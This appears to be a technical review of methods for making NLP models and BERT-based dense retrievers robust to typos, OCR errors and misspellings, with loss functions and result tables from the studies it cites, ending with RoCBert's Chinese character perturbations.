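A character confusion matrix is a table of probabilities. Each row stands for a character in the original text, each column for a character that could appear in its place. An extra symbol, ε, means "no character", so the column for ε gives the probabilities of deletions and the row for ε those of insertions. To damage a word, a program adds ε before, between and after the letters, draws a replacement for every symbol from its row, and removes any ε that is left. Here it damages "York" with one substitution, one deletion and one insertion:

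| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Add empty slots | ε Y ε o ε r ε k ε |
| Draw a replacement for each symbol | ε V ε o ε ε ε k s |
| Remove the empty slots | Voks |

For training, Namysl and colleagues used a uniform matrix with a noise level $\eta$ of 10 per cent. Every letter has a probability of $\eta/3$ of disappearing and $\eta/3$ of turning into a random other character, and every gap has a probability of $\eta/3$ of gaining a random character. "York" has four letters and five gaps, so it stays intact with probability

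$$\left(1-\tfrac{2\eta}{3}\right)^4\left(1-\tfrac{\eta}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.64$$

A ten-letter word stays intact only 35 per cent of the time. By contrast, Karpukhin and colleagues trained their translation models on text with at most one edit per word, whatever its length.

Namysl and colleagues built a second matrix from the errors of Tesseract, an open-source program that converts images of text into characters. They aligned its output on a large collection of documents with the correct text and counted the errors. In this matrix, characters mostly turn into others of a similar shape, such as "I" into "1". They used it mainly for testing, so most of their models were not trained on this pattern of errors.

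### Two objectives

Both training methods use a clean sentence $x$ and a damaged copy $\tilde{x}$, with a fresh copy on each pass through the data. The first adds the ordinary loss on the damaged copy to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ on the clean sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{augm}} = \mathcal{L}_0(x,y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0(\tilde{x},y)$$

Here $y$ denotes the correct labels and $\alpha$ is the weight of the added term. A damaged word keeps its original label, on the assumption that a reader could still work it out. Namysl and colleagues put the limit of this assumption at about 20 per cent wrong characters.

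The second method adds a consistency loss, which they call stability training. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives label $j$ for word $i$ of the clean sentence, and $q_{ij}$ the probability it gives for the same word in the damaged copy. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stabil}} = \mathcal{L}_0(x,y) + \alpha \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The double sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outputs. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become less similar.

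To see the difference in a simplified case, suppose the only labels are "location" and "organisation", and "York" is a location. Suppose also that the ordinary loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label.

| Model's behaviour | Probability of "location", clean | Probability of "location", damaged | Added loss, noisy example | Added loss, consistency |
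|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean word, unsure of the damaged one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Wrong on both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Unsure of the clean word, right on the damaged one | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The consistency term doesn't penalise a mistake that the model makes on both copies, so the loss on the clean sentence has to correct it. The term also penalises the model for doing better on the damaged word than on the clean one. However, it doesn't need correct labels, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled text. Namysl and colleagues did not try this.

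### Clean text, scanning errors and misspellings

They tested both methods on one English collection with four kinds of word vectors and on two German collections with two kinds each, which gives eight comparisons. Nearly all of these vectors came from models pretrained on other text and stayed fixed, so the noisy training mainly changed the smaller labelling network that takes them as input.

The table gives F1 scores for English with vectors from FLAIR, a language model that reads text letter by letter, followed by the average gain over clean training across all eight comparisons. F1 combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of actual names that the program finds.

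| Test text | Clean training | Noisy examples | Consistency loss | Average gain, noisy examples | Average gain, consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.05 | 92.56 | 91.99 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Scanning errors | 76.44 | 84.79 | 84.39 | +10.3 | +9.5 |
| Misspellings, Belinkov and Bisk's lists | 75.09 | 83.57 | 82.43 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Misspellings, a second set of lists | 87.57 | 90.50 | 90.19 | +6.4 | +5.7 |

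Training with uniform random noise therefore helped the programs handle scanning errors and human misspellings that were absent from training, while barely lowering their scores on clean text. Noisy examples worked slightly better than the consistency loss, scoring higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons on damaged text and seven of the eight on clean text. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because both methods used $\alpha = 1$, which is within the range of 0.5 to 2 that worked best when Namysl and colleagues varied the weight for an English model.

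The gain of half a point on clean English text was probably chance. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021) trained each model five times with different random starting points. The average score was 92.54 after training without noise and 92.39 after training with the same uniform noise.

The scanning errors in the 2020 study came from the Tesseract matrix, not from actual scans, and the misspellings came from lists that contain few names. In a later test set built from the same lists, the misspellings affected 15.5 per cent of all words but only 8.2 per cent of the words in names. Such a test largely measures whether a program can recognise an intact name among misspelled words, and is weaker evidence of how well it recognises misspelled names. Recognising intact names is still useful, and the training did improve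 the labels of undamaged words in damaged sentences.

### Learning to make scanning errors

In the 2020 study, training with the Tesseract matrix was at most slightly better than training with the uniform one. The later study tested whether imitating scanning errors more closely would help more. A confusion matrix treats each character separately, with the same probabilities throughout the text, so most sentences have a similar share of damaged words. In real scanned text, many sentences have no errors and a few are almost illegible.

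To imitate this, Namysl and colleagues trained a network to translate correct text into text with scanning errors. They made the training pairs automatically, by turning 10 million English sentences into images with 90 fonts and random distortions and then running Tesseract on the images. The network writes the damaged text one character at a time:

$$p(\tilde{x}\mid x) = \prod_i p(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{i-1},\,x)$$

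The network predicts probabilities for each character from the whole original text and the characters already written, so it can learn, for instance, that certain pairs of letters tend to merge. To generate errors, it samples each character from these probabilities, because always choosing the most probable one would produce the same output for a given text every time.

The new tests used actual Tesseract output on images of the test sentences, with different distortions and backgrounds from those in training. The table gives F1 for English names, with noisy examples as the training method. The last column combines uniform noise with a version of FLAIR that Namysl and colleagues retrained on the Tesseract output.

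| Test text | Clean training | Uniform noise | Tesseract matrix | Learned errors | Uniform noise, retrained FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.54 | 92.39 | 92.56 | 92.76 | 92.45 |
| Tesseract 4, 3.5% of words wrong | 91.50 | 91.93 | 92.04 | 92.37 | 92.17 |
| Tesseract 4, 16.4% wrong | 84.71 | 88.01 | 88.62 | 89.39 | 90.12 |
| Tesseract 3, 22.7% wrong | 80.48 | 85.59 | 85.29 | 85.38 | 87.28 |
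| Misspellings from lists, 15.5% wrong | 88.79 | 90.77 | 90.82 | 90.92 | 91.10 |

Realistic noise beat uniform noise when the same version of Tesseract produced the training and test errors. On the harder Tesseract 4 text, learned errors raised the score by 4.7 points and uniform noise by 3.3. With an older version of Tesseract or with human misspellings, the three kinds of noise were nearly equal. Knowing the source of the errors therefore adds a point or so, and learning to imitate them takes little data, since a generator trained on only 1,000 pairs of sentences beat uniform noise on the Tesseract 4 texts.

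It is less clear which property of the learned errors helped. The generator in the table damages each word separately, so it cannot imitate a bad patch on the page that makes a whole sentence illegible. A second generator, which reads whole sentences, can do this but scored lower on all but the easiest text. This suggests that which errors occur within words matters more than how errors cluster. However, the second generator often failed on long sentences, which may have hidden any benefit from clustering.

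The retrained language model gave larger gains on the more damaged scans, and these gains carried over to Tesseract 3 and, to a small extent, to misspellings. It may have done better because it was trained on millions of damaged sentences, whereas the labelling network had only 14,041 training sentences, with new errors added on each pass. Namysl and colleagues note that the original and retrained versions of FLAIR may also differ in other training details.

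Correcting the text first worked less well. The spell-checker Hunspell raised the score on the harder Tesseract 4 text only from 84.71 to 85.80, even with the unrealistic advantage of having every word of the test set added to its dictionary. Using a neural corrector instead lowered the score from 84.71 to 84.50. It restored 25 per cent of all misread words but only 10 per cent of those in names, which are rare in the text such systems learn from.

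### Error profiles of different writers

Different writers make different errors. Náplava and colleagues based their training noise on corrected texts in English, Czech, German and Russian. Their program, KaziText, counts eight kinds of error: missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common confusions such as "a" for "the". A profile records how often one group of writers makes each kind of error and how much their error rate varies between sentences. KaziText draws a separate rate for each sentence, so some sentences get many more errors than others.

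The noisy part of each model's training text combined all the profiles for its language. The training and test profiles came from different parts of the corrected texts, so the models could not simply learn the test errors, but the error frequencies were similar. This gave the trained models an advantage they would not have if their developer knew nothing about the users.

Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. As they raised the share of edited words, the performance of models trained on clean text fell roughly in proportion. The decline was similar for the errors of Czech pupils and those of foreign learners, although the two groups make different errors. The pupils made errors in 6.4 per cent of words and the learners in 27.1 per cent. In grammatical analysis of Czech, training worked best when the noise level was close to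 that of the test text, so corrected texts are useful for deciding how many errors to add.

The conclusion has exceptions, some in the same study. Lowercasing a whole English text cut the F1 score for names from 91.68 to 49.01. In German, the score fell only from 82.65 to 73.61, because German capitalises all nouns and a capital letter is therefore a weaker clue to a name. Removing all accents from Czech text lowered the translation system's score by about ten BLEU points. Training noise should therefore at least include the kinds of error that affect features the task depends on.

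This evidence also doesn't settle whether realistic noise is better than uniform noise for training, because Náplava and colleagues compared one human profile with another and did not train any model on uniformly random edits.

### Realistic errors for spelling correctors

Spelling correctors seem to gain more from realistic errors than name recognisers do. Jayanthi and colleagues found gains of 9 to 12 percentage points on learners' essays. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, ran a similar comparison for search at the software company HubSpot. They looked for pairs of queries that the same user had typed in quick succession, where the two differed by one edit and one was at least 15 times as common as the other. This gave 195,665 probable typos with their corrections.

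They used these pairs to measure how often each type of edit occurs, which characters people confuse, and where in a query errors fall. Substitutions made up 39 per cent of the errors, insertions 33, deletions 18 and swaps 11, and errors were more common towards the end of a query. They then trained identical correctors on the same texts, some with errors that followed these statistics and others with uniformly random errors.

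The corrector trained on realistic errors restored 56.8 per cent of the search typos, against 43.7 per cent for the other corrector. This 13-point gap overstates the benefit of realistic errors, because the test used the same pairs from which the statistics came. On three separate lists of English misspellings, with correctors trained on books, the advantage was 2.3 to 4.1 points. Training on realistic errors also made the corrector slightly more likely to change correct words, as in Jayanthi and colleagues' study.

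Bourne (2024), in *Scrambled text*, reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model he trained to correct text from scanned nineteenth-century newspapers. Training with error probabilities estimated separately for each character worked better than training with uniform probabilities, and too little noise was better than too much.

Correctors may benefit more because they have to produce the exact word. To turn "Vork" into "York", a corrector has to identify "Y" as a likely original for "V", while a name recogniser only has to identify the word after "New" as probably part of a place name. This would also explain why the exact error pattern made so little difference to Namysl and colleagues' models.

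An error model for one source may not suit another. *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024) cites a ratio of about five substitutions to one insertion and one deletion in scanned text, whereas insertions and deletions made up half of the HubSpot typos. Moving between languages worked better for Kuznetsov and Urdiales, who transferred their English statistics to Russian, Arabic and Greek by matching the keys on the keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also generates typos from keyboard layouts.

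### Where the real errors come from

Every collection of real errors depends on how its compilers found them. Wikipedia's revision history is large, but its edits also include new facts, rewording and vandalism. For a cleaner source, Hagiwara and Mita (2019, *GitHub Typo Corpus*) used GitHub, a website where programmers share software and briefly describe each change. They collected changes whose description contained the word "typo" and removed those in programming languages. A simple classifier then classified about three-quarters of the English edits as corrections that did not change the meaning. In a sample of 142 such corrections, only 39 per cent fixed spelling, and most of the others concerned punctuation, capitals, grammar or word choice.

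For *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) collected new typing errors by having three people retype 1,190 questions about Wikipedia articles. The typists could see the original question but not what they were typing, so they could not correct their mistakes.

| Source | Size | Language | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected learner essays, as used by Náplava and colleagues | About 196,000 sentences | English, Czech, German, Russian | Many grammatical errors; 6 to 22% of words affected |
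| Wikipedia revisions, as collected by Max and Wisniewski | About 147,000 errors | French | Only errors that a later editor noticed |
| GitHub Typo Corpus | 353,055 edits | 96% English | Technical writing; only changes described as a "typo" |
| HubSpot search logs | 195,665 pairs | Mainly English words and names | Short queries with a single edit |
| NoiseQA | 1,190 questions | English | Copied text, so few errors from not knowing a spelling |

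None of these collections was made for name recognition, which also needs a label for every word. *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) therefore still tested on artificial errors. Some came from a confusion matrix with probabilities of $p/3$, and others came from running text recognition on images of sentences.

The NoiseQA questions allow a test with errors in their original context. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT to find the answer to a question in a passage, first on about 90,000 clean questions and then on these together with damaged copies. The copies contained either generated typing errors or speech-recognition errors. To produce the speech-recognition errors, they had one program read the questions aloud and another transcribe them. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

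| Training questions | Clean test | Generated typing errors | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 84.66 | 74.43 | 81.84 |
| With generated typing errors | 83.89 | 78.83 | 82.22 |
| With speech-recognition errors | 83.41 | 76.65 | 82.43 |

Training on typing errors recovered 43 per cent of the drop in performance on generated errors but only 13 per cent of the drop on retyped questions. The gain on retyped questions was 0.4 points, which is smaller than the 0.8 points lost on clean questions and, with 1,190 questions, could be due to chance. Training on speech-recognition errors helped at least as much on the retyped questions, so matching the type of error more closely brought no visible benefit.

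The amount of noise may have been a larger problem. The typing-error generator damaged about a quarter of the words, while the typists damaged about 9 per cent. Náplava and colleagues' results suggest that a rate closer to the typists' would have worked better.

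## BERT-based search trained on mistyped queries

In the NoiseQA tests, BERT received each question with the passage that contained the answer. A search system has to find that passage first, often among millions, and a single typo in the question can make it fail.

### Queries and passages as vectors

Older search methods match words. The most common one, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever instead uses a language model such as BERT to turn the query into one vector, $\mathbf{q}$, and each passage into another, $\mathbf{p}$. It scores the passage by the dot product $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}$, so it can find a relevant passage that shares few words with the query. The retriever computes the passage vectors once and stores them, so at search time it only encodes the query and looks up the passages with the highest scores.

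A common training method turns the scores of a set of candidate passages into shares that add up to 1:

$$s(p\mid q) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}'}}$$

It then minimises $-\log s(p^+\mid q)$, where $p^+$ is the relevant passage. This moves the query's vector towards that passage and away from the others.

A typo changes the tokens from which BERT computes the query vector. For example, "information" is one token, but "infromation" becomes four. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, put one typo into each of 6,975 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing questions and 8.8 million passages. In more than three-quarters of the queries, two or three tokens changed. The queries averaged only seven tokens, so one typo often altered about a third of BERT's input. The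 more tokens changed, the further the query vector moved and the worse the results became. Because the collection contains millions of passages, even a moderate shift can rank many wrong ones above the right one.

### Typos in half of the training queries

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, fine-tuned a BERT retriever on about 503,000 MS MARCO queries. Each time a query came up in training, it had a 50% chance of being given one typo. The typo was a random insertion, deletion or substitution, a swap of neighbouring letters, or a keyboard slip, always in a word of more than three letters. The test queries had the same five kinds of typo.

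The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR@10} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of test queries and $r_q$ is the position of the first relevant passage in the results for query $q$. A query counts as 0 if the top ten results contain no relevant passage. The table also includes a reranker, a second BERT model that reads the query together with each passage the retriever found. The reranker is more accurate than the retriever but far too slow to run on millions of passages.

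| System | Clean queries | Mistyped queries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Retriever, clean training | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Retriever, typos in training | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Reranker, clean training | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| Reranker, typos in training | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

Training on typos recovered half of the score the retriever lost to typos and did not lower its score on clean queries. It also raised the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 1,000 results for mistyped queries, from 71.2 per cent after clean training to 85.7 per cent. That share limits what a reranker can achieve, because a reranker can't promote a passage that the retriever missed.

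Random edits had barely helped BERT classify film reviews under attack, but the retriever had about 60 times as many training texts, and its test typos were random rather than chosen to fool it. The experiment doesn't test transfer to new kinds of typo, since all five kinds were in training. Zhuang and Zuccon tried only one natural error, "sydeny climate", a query they found in the test set. The retriever trained on clean queries did not rank the relevant passage in its top 1,000, while the one trained on typos ranked it 127th.

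The first two rows suggest that dense retrievers trained without typos are much more sensitive to them than word matching is, but the gap depends on which words contain the typos. In the 2021 tests, typos could occur in words such as "what", which have little effect on BM25's results. The 2022 tests kept typos out of such words, and BM25 lost 49 per cent of its score, while a BERT retriever lost 58 per cent.

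### Self-teaching and a character-based encoder

The 2022 paper changed both the training objective and the encoder. The new objective, self-teaching, takes a clean query $q$ and a mistyped copy $q'$ and compares the scores that the retriever gives the same passages for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}} = -\log s(p^+\mid q) \;+\; \sum_{p} s(p\mid q')\,\log\frac{s(p\mid q')}{s(p\mid q)}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean query. The second is a consistency loss like the one Namysl and colleagues used in name recognition, but with passages instead of labels. Training treats the clean query's scores in this term as fixed, so the mistyped query's scores move towards them.

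Suppose there are three passages, and the clean query gives them shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the relevant passage first. If the mistyped query gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, an ordinary loss is the same for both queries, because it depends only on the relevant passage's share. The consistency term is 0.07, so training still moves the other two passages back towards their original order. This matters in MS MARCO because most queries have only one passage marked as relevant, although others may be nearly as good.

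The new encoder, CharacterBERT, replaces BERT's tokenizer with a character CNN, so the misspelling "infromation" remains one unit. Zhuang and Zuccon tested every combination of encoder and training, so the table, which gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO, shows the gain from each separately.

| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, mistyped | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, mistyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.327 | 0.159 |
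| Typos in half of the queries | 0.325 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.251 |
| Self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.263 |

Most of the improvement comes from including typos in training, which raised the score on mistyped queries by 0.079 with BERT and 0.092 with CharacterBERT. Switching from BERT to CharacterBERT added 0.023 without typos in training and about 0.035 with them. Self-teaching added only 0.013 or 0.012 over simply training on typos. A character-based encoder therefore helps little unless it is trained on typos, as Belinkov and Bisk's results with translation models had already suggested. Some of the gain from switching encoders may also come from other differences between the two models, which were pretrained separately.

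CharacterBERT took only a millisecond longer per query. However, using it for the queries and ordinary BERT for the passages worked much worse than using it for both, so switching to CharacterBERT would mean encoding the whole collection again.

The BERT retriever in the first row was also a weak baseline. Two retrievers with more elaborate training, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, scored 0.200 and 0.199 on the mistyped queries without typos added to their training. Zhuang and Zuccon did not apply self-teaching to either because training them takes a lot of computation, so it could help a stronger retriever less.

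### Real typos and spell-checkers

Zhuang and Zuccon built a collection called DL-Typo to test the retrievers on real typos. It contains 60 mistyped queries from AOL search logs, with corrections by human annotators. They ran both versions of each query through seven retrieval systems and judged the relevance of every passage that any system ranked in its top ten, about 64 passages per query. The measure is nDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten results and equals 1 when the most relevant passages come first.

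CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 0.473 on the mistyped queries, compared with 0.283 for BERT with clean training. The retrievers ranked in the same order as on generated typos, but with only 60 queries, the differences among the four trained on typos were not statistically significant. The collection also contains equal numbers of insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions. It therefore tests whether the training works for the words and letters that people actually get wrong, but not whether it works for unfamiliar kinds of error.

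The training recovered 43 per cent of the loss on these queries. On two other query sets with randomly generated typos, it recovered 71 and 62 per cent by the same measure. This suggests that tests with random typos overstate the benefit for real users, though the queries also differ across the three sets.

Search engines usually correct the query before searching, so the 2022 paper compared self-teaching with two spell-checkers, pyspellchecker (a free rule-based program) and Microsoft's Bing spell-checker.

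| System | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, mistyped | DL-Typo, corrected by hand | DL-Typo, as typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean training | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |
| BERT with pyspellchecker | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
| BERT with Bing's checker | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |

Bing's checker was clearly better than self-teaching and removed nearly all the damage from real typos. The free checker did as well as self-teaching on DL-Typo but worse on MS MARCO, where it also lowered the score on clean queries by changing words that were already right.

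Bing's checker may have learned from some of the test queries. Microsoft built it from web pages and the behaviour of search users, the MS MARCO queries come from Bing, and the DL-Typo queries come from a spelling corpus published in 2017. The checker recovered more of the loss on real typos than on generated ones, while self-teaching did the opposite. This makes sense if the checker had learned which errors people make, since the retriever was trained on random ones. Zhuang and Zuccon did not combine a checker with a retriever trained on typos, so it is unclear whether the training still helps once a good checker has corrected the query.

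### Contrastive training

Another approach compares query vectors directly instead of comparing the scores they produce. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, added a contrastive loss that moves a query's vector towards that of its mistyped copy and away from those of other queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,q')}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,q')}+\sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(q,q_j^-)}}$$

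Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two vectors and the $q_j^-$ are other queries. On mistyped MS MARCO queries, this loss alone raised MRR@10 from 0.151 to 0.194. Ordinary training on typos raised it to 0.220, and combining them raised it to 0.228.

The same study shows that the harm from a typo depends on which word contains it. The combined method scored 0.176 instead of 0.228 when typos fell only in phrases that also appeared in the relevant passage, which were mostly names. Typos also did more harm in words that were rare in the training queries. The smaller gain on DL-Typo could be partly explained by this if real typos fall on rare names more often than random ones do.

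Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tested whether their retriever had only learned to ignore misspelled words. They deleted the mistyped words and gave the rest of each query to a retriever trained without typos. This worked nearly as well as their method when the deleted word was unimportant, such as "was" in "Where was president Lincoln born?", but much worse when it was essential. Their retriever did better at every level of word importance, so it must have recovered some of the meaning of the misspelled words.

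Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, extended self-teaching in two ways. Their method, dual self-teaching, also works in reverse: given a passage, the model has to rank the queries in the training batch, and its ranking should be the same whether those queries contain typos or not. This separates a mistyped query from other queries that it might otherwise resemble. They also used 40 mistyped copies of each query instead of one. The full loss is

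$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\big[(1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{P}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{Q}\big]+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[(1-\sigma)\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{P,k}+\sigma\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{Q,k}\big]$$

The CE terms are ordinary losses on clean queries, and the KL terms compare the scores for clean queries with those for the $k$th set of mistyped copies. $P$ marks the ranking of passages and $Q$ the ranking of queries. The weights are $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$.

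Tasawong and colleagues retrained the earlier methods in the same set-up, so their comparison is the most useful. The table gives scores on mistyped queries, using MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo.

| Training | BERT, MS MARCO | CharacterBERT, MS MARCO | BERT, DL-Typo | CharacterBERT, DL-Typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.143 | 0.162 | 0.276 | 0.268 |
| With typos | 0.227 | 0.258 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
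| With typos and contrastive loss | 0.234 | 0.263 | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| Self-teaching | 0.237 | 0.274 | 0.392 | 0.469 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.260 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.529 |

On clean MS MARCO queries, all ten models scored between 0.321 and 0.336, so none of these methods noticeably harmed performance on them. With BERT on DL-Typo, self-teaching scored slightly below simple training on typos, the reverse of the 2022 result, but 60 queries are too few to rank the two methods reliably.

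Using more copies and ranking queries both contributed to the gain from dual self-teaching. With BERT on MS MARCO, self-teaching with one copy and no query ranking scored 0.237. Using 40 copies alone raised the score to 0.249, ranking queries alone raised it to 0.251, and doing both raised it to 0.260. Ten copies scored nearly as well as 40, at 0.258, and cut the training time from 31 hours to 20.

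Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, also used many copies at once, but in the contrastive loss. For a query $q$ with $K$ mistyped copies $q'_1,\dots,q'_K$, they average that loss over the copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(q,q'_k)$$

The loss compares each mistyped copy with the unrelated queries but not with the other copies, so it can pull all the copies towards the clean query $q$ at once. When the model ranks queries for a passage, the passage takes the place of $q$, and the clean query counts as one more copy.

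This raised MRR@10 on mistyped MS MARCO queries from 0.170 to 0.178 for their earlier contrastive method and from 0.259 to 0.261 for dual self-teaching. A third method improved much more, from 0.140 to 0.213, but its original version was trained without typos, so the gain comes mainly from adding typos rather than from handling many copies at once.

These methods usually change the passage vectors too, so the search company has to recompute them all. Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, avoided this by retraining only the query encoder. One part of their loss moves the vectors of noisy queries towards those of the clean originals. Another penalises any movement of the clean queries' vectors from their old positions, and without it the ranking collapsed. For a collection of Google questions, retraining took less than an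 hour on one graphics processor. Campos and colleagues report about the same benefit as from ordinary training on noisy queries.

A music search system at Apple uses real misspellings in a similar way. Aggarwal, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search*, trained a retriever to bring failed queries close to the reworded queries that then worked for the same users. They also replaced words in a fifth of the training queries with invented spellings that sound the same, such as "payfone" for "payphone". Apple tested the retriever alongside its existing word-matching search on users worldwide. Searches with no results fell by 86 per cent, and the share of searches that led to a play or similar action rose by 7.93 per cent for rare queries and 0.14 per cent for the most common ones. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it doesn't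 isolate the effect of training on misspellings.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Many newer retrievers use large language models in place of BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested several using Zhuang and Zuccon's typo generator, again with one typo per query. On MS MARCO, typos lowered nDCG@10 by about 42 per cent for Contriever, an older BERT-style retriever, and by 17 per cent for a newer one, BGE-M3. Qwen3, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models, lost 6 to 12 per cent.

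For comparison, CharacterBERT with dual self-teaching loses 13 per cent of its MRR@10 on mistyped MS MARCO queries. The comparison favours the newer models, because nDCG falls more slowly than reciprocal rank when the relevant passage ranks lower. It still suggests that a large language model can tolerate typos about as well as BERT with the best special training.

Larger models seem to be more robust to typos. On a collection of Google questions, the loss fell from 17.4 per cent for the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1 per cent for the one with 8 billion. Noisy web text in pretraining may also help, though Li and colleagues did not test this. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that two embedding models (models that turn texts into vectors) built on Mistral-7B were more robust to social media typos than those based on BERT or T5. It suggests that social media posts in the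 Mistral-based models' training data may be the reason.

The choice of language model does not guarantee this tolerance. ReasonEmbed, which also starts from Qwen3 but specialises in queries that require reasoning, lost about 27 per cent on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues noticed that retrievers whose vectors point in similar directions tended to lose more from typos. They then trained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out, which greatly reduced the vectors' average similarity but did not make the retriever consistently more robust. They did not train any of these retrievers on mistyped queries, so it is unknown how much self-teaching would add.

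For the three general-purpose retrievers, typos did less harm than changes of wording. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered scores on MS MARCO by 22 to 27 per cent for all the models in the study. Some of that loss came from poor synonyms. For example, the program turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

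## Chinese and other scripts

Swapping, dropping or adding letters requires an alphabet. Chinese has thousands of characters, each of which stands for a syllable and usually has its own meaning. Most people type them by entering their pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then choosing from a list of candidates. A common typo is therefore a real character that has the right sound but the wrong meaning. Someone trying to get past a filter can also use a similar-looking character or write the two halves of a character separately. *RoCBert* (Su, Shi et al., 2022) shows these changes in a sentence that begins with "Kobe's spirit".

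| Change | Text | Pinyin of the name | Meaning of the new characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 科比的精神 | kē bǐ | |
| Same sound | 克比的精神 | kè bǐ | 克 "gram" |
| Similar shape | 科此的精神 | kē cǐ | 此 "this" |
| Split characters | 禾斗匕匕的精神 | hé dǒu bǐ bǐ | "grain", "ladle", "dagger", "dagger" |
| Pinyin | kebi的精神 | kebi | |
| Pinyin with a look-alike digit | keb1的精神 | | |

Random substitution would rarely produce the errors in the second or third row, because RoCBert's vocabulary has 14,642 Chinese characters and a random one seldom sounds or looks like the correct character.

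Letter errors do occur in Chinese, but in the pinyin that people type, which the reader never sees. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype Chinese sentences. In a question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church, one typist swapped the two letters of "er" while entering 第二 (dì èr, "second"), and the software produced 地热 (dìrè, "geothermal heat"). In a sample of 240 typed sentences, 44 per cent of the errors came from wrong pinyin and 56 per cent from choosing the wrong word after typing the right pinyin.

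### RoCBert: damaged text in pretraining

Su and colleagues added damaged text to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from unlabelled text before fine-tuning. Their model has the same basic design as BERT but reads single characters. A program damages each sentence in three steps:

1. It decides how many characters to change. The average is 15 per cent, the highest share that did not hinder readers in a manual check.
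2. It picks characters, favouring words that matter to the sentence.
3. It applies one of nine changes to each: the sound, shape, splitting and pinyin changes above, a synonym, a look-alike symbol, an insertion, a swap or a deletion. With a probability of 30 per cent it then applies another change on top, which is how "kebi" can become "keb1".

For the second step, a separate language model measures how much its loss rises when a word $w$ is deleted. If that rise is $\Delta_w$ and the word has $|w|$ characters, the program picks each of them with probability

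$$p = \frac{e^{\Delta_w}}{|w|\sum_{w'} e^{\Delta_{w'}}}$$

In a three-word sentence with rises of 2, 1 and 0, the words have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program never searches for weaknesses in the model it is training, so this is noise-augmented training, although Su and colleagues call the damaged texts adversarial.

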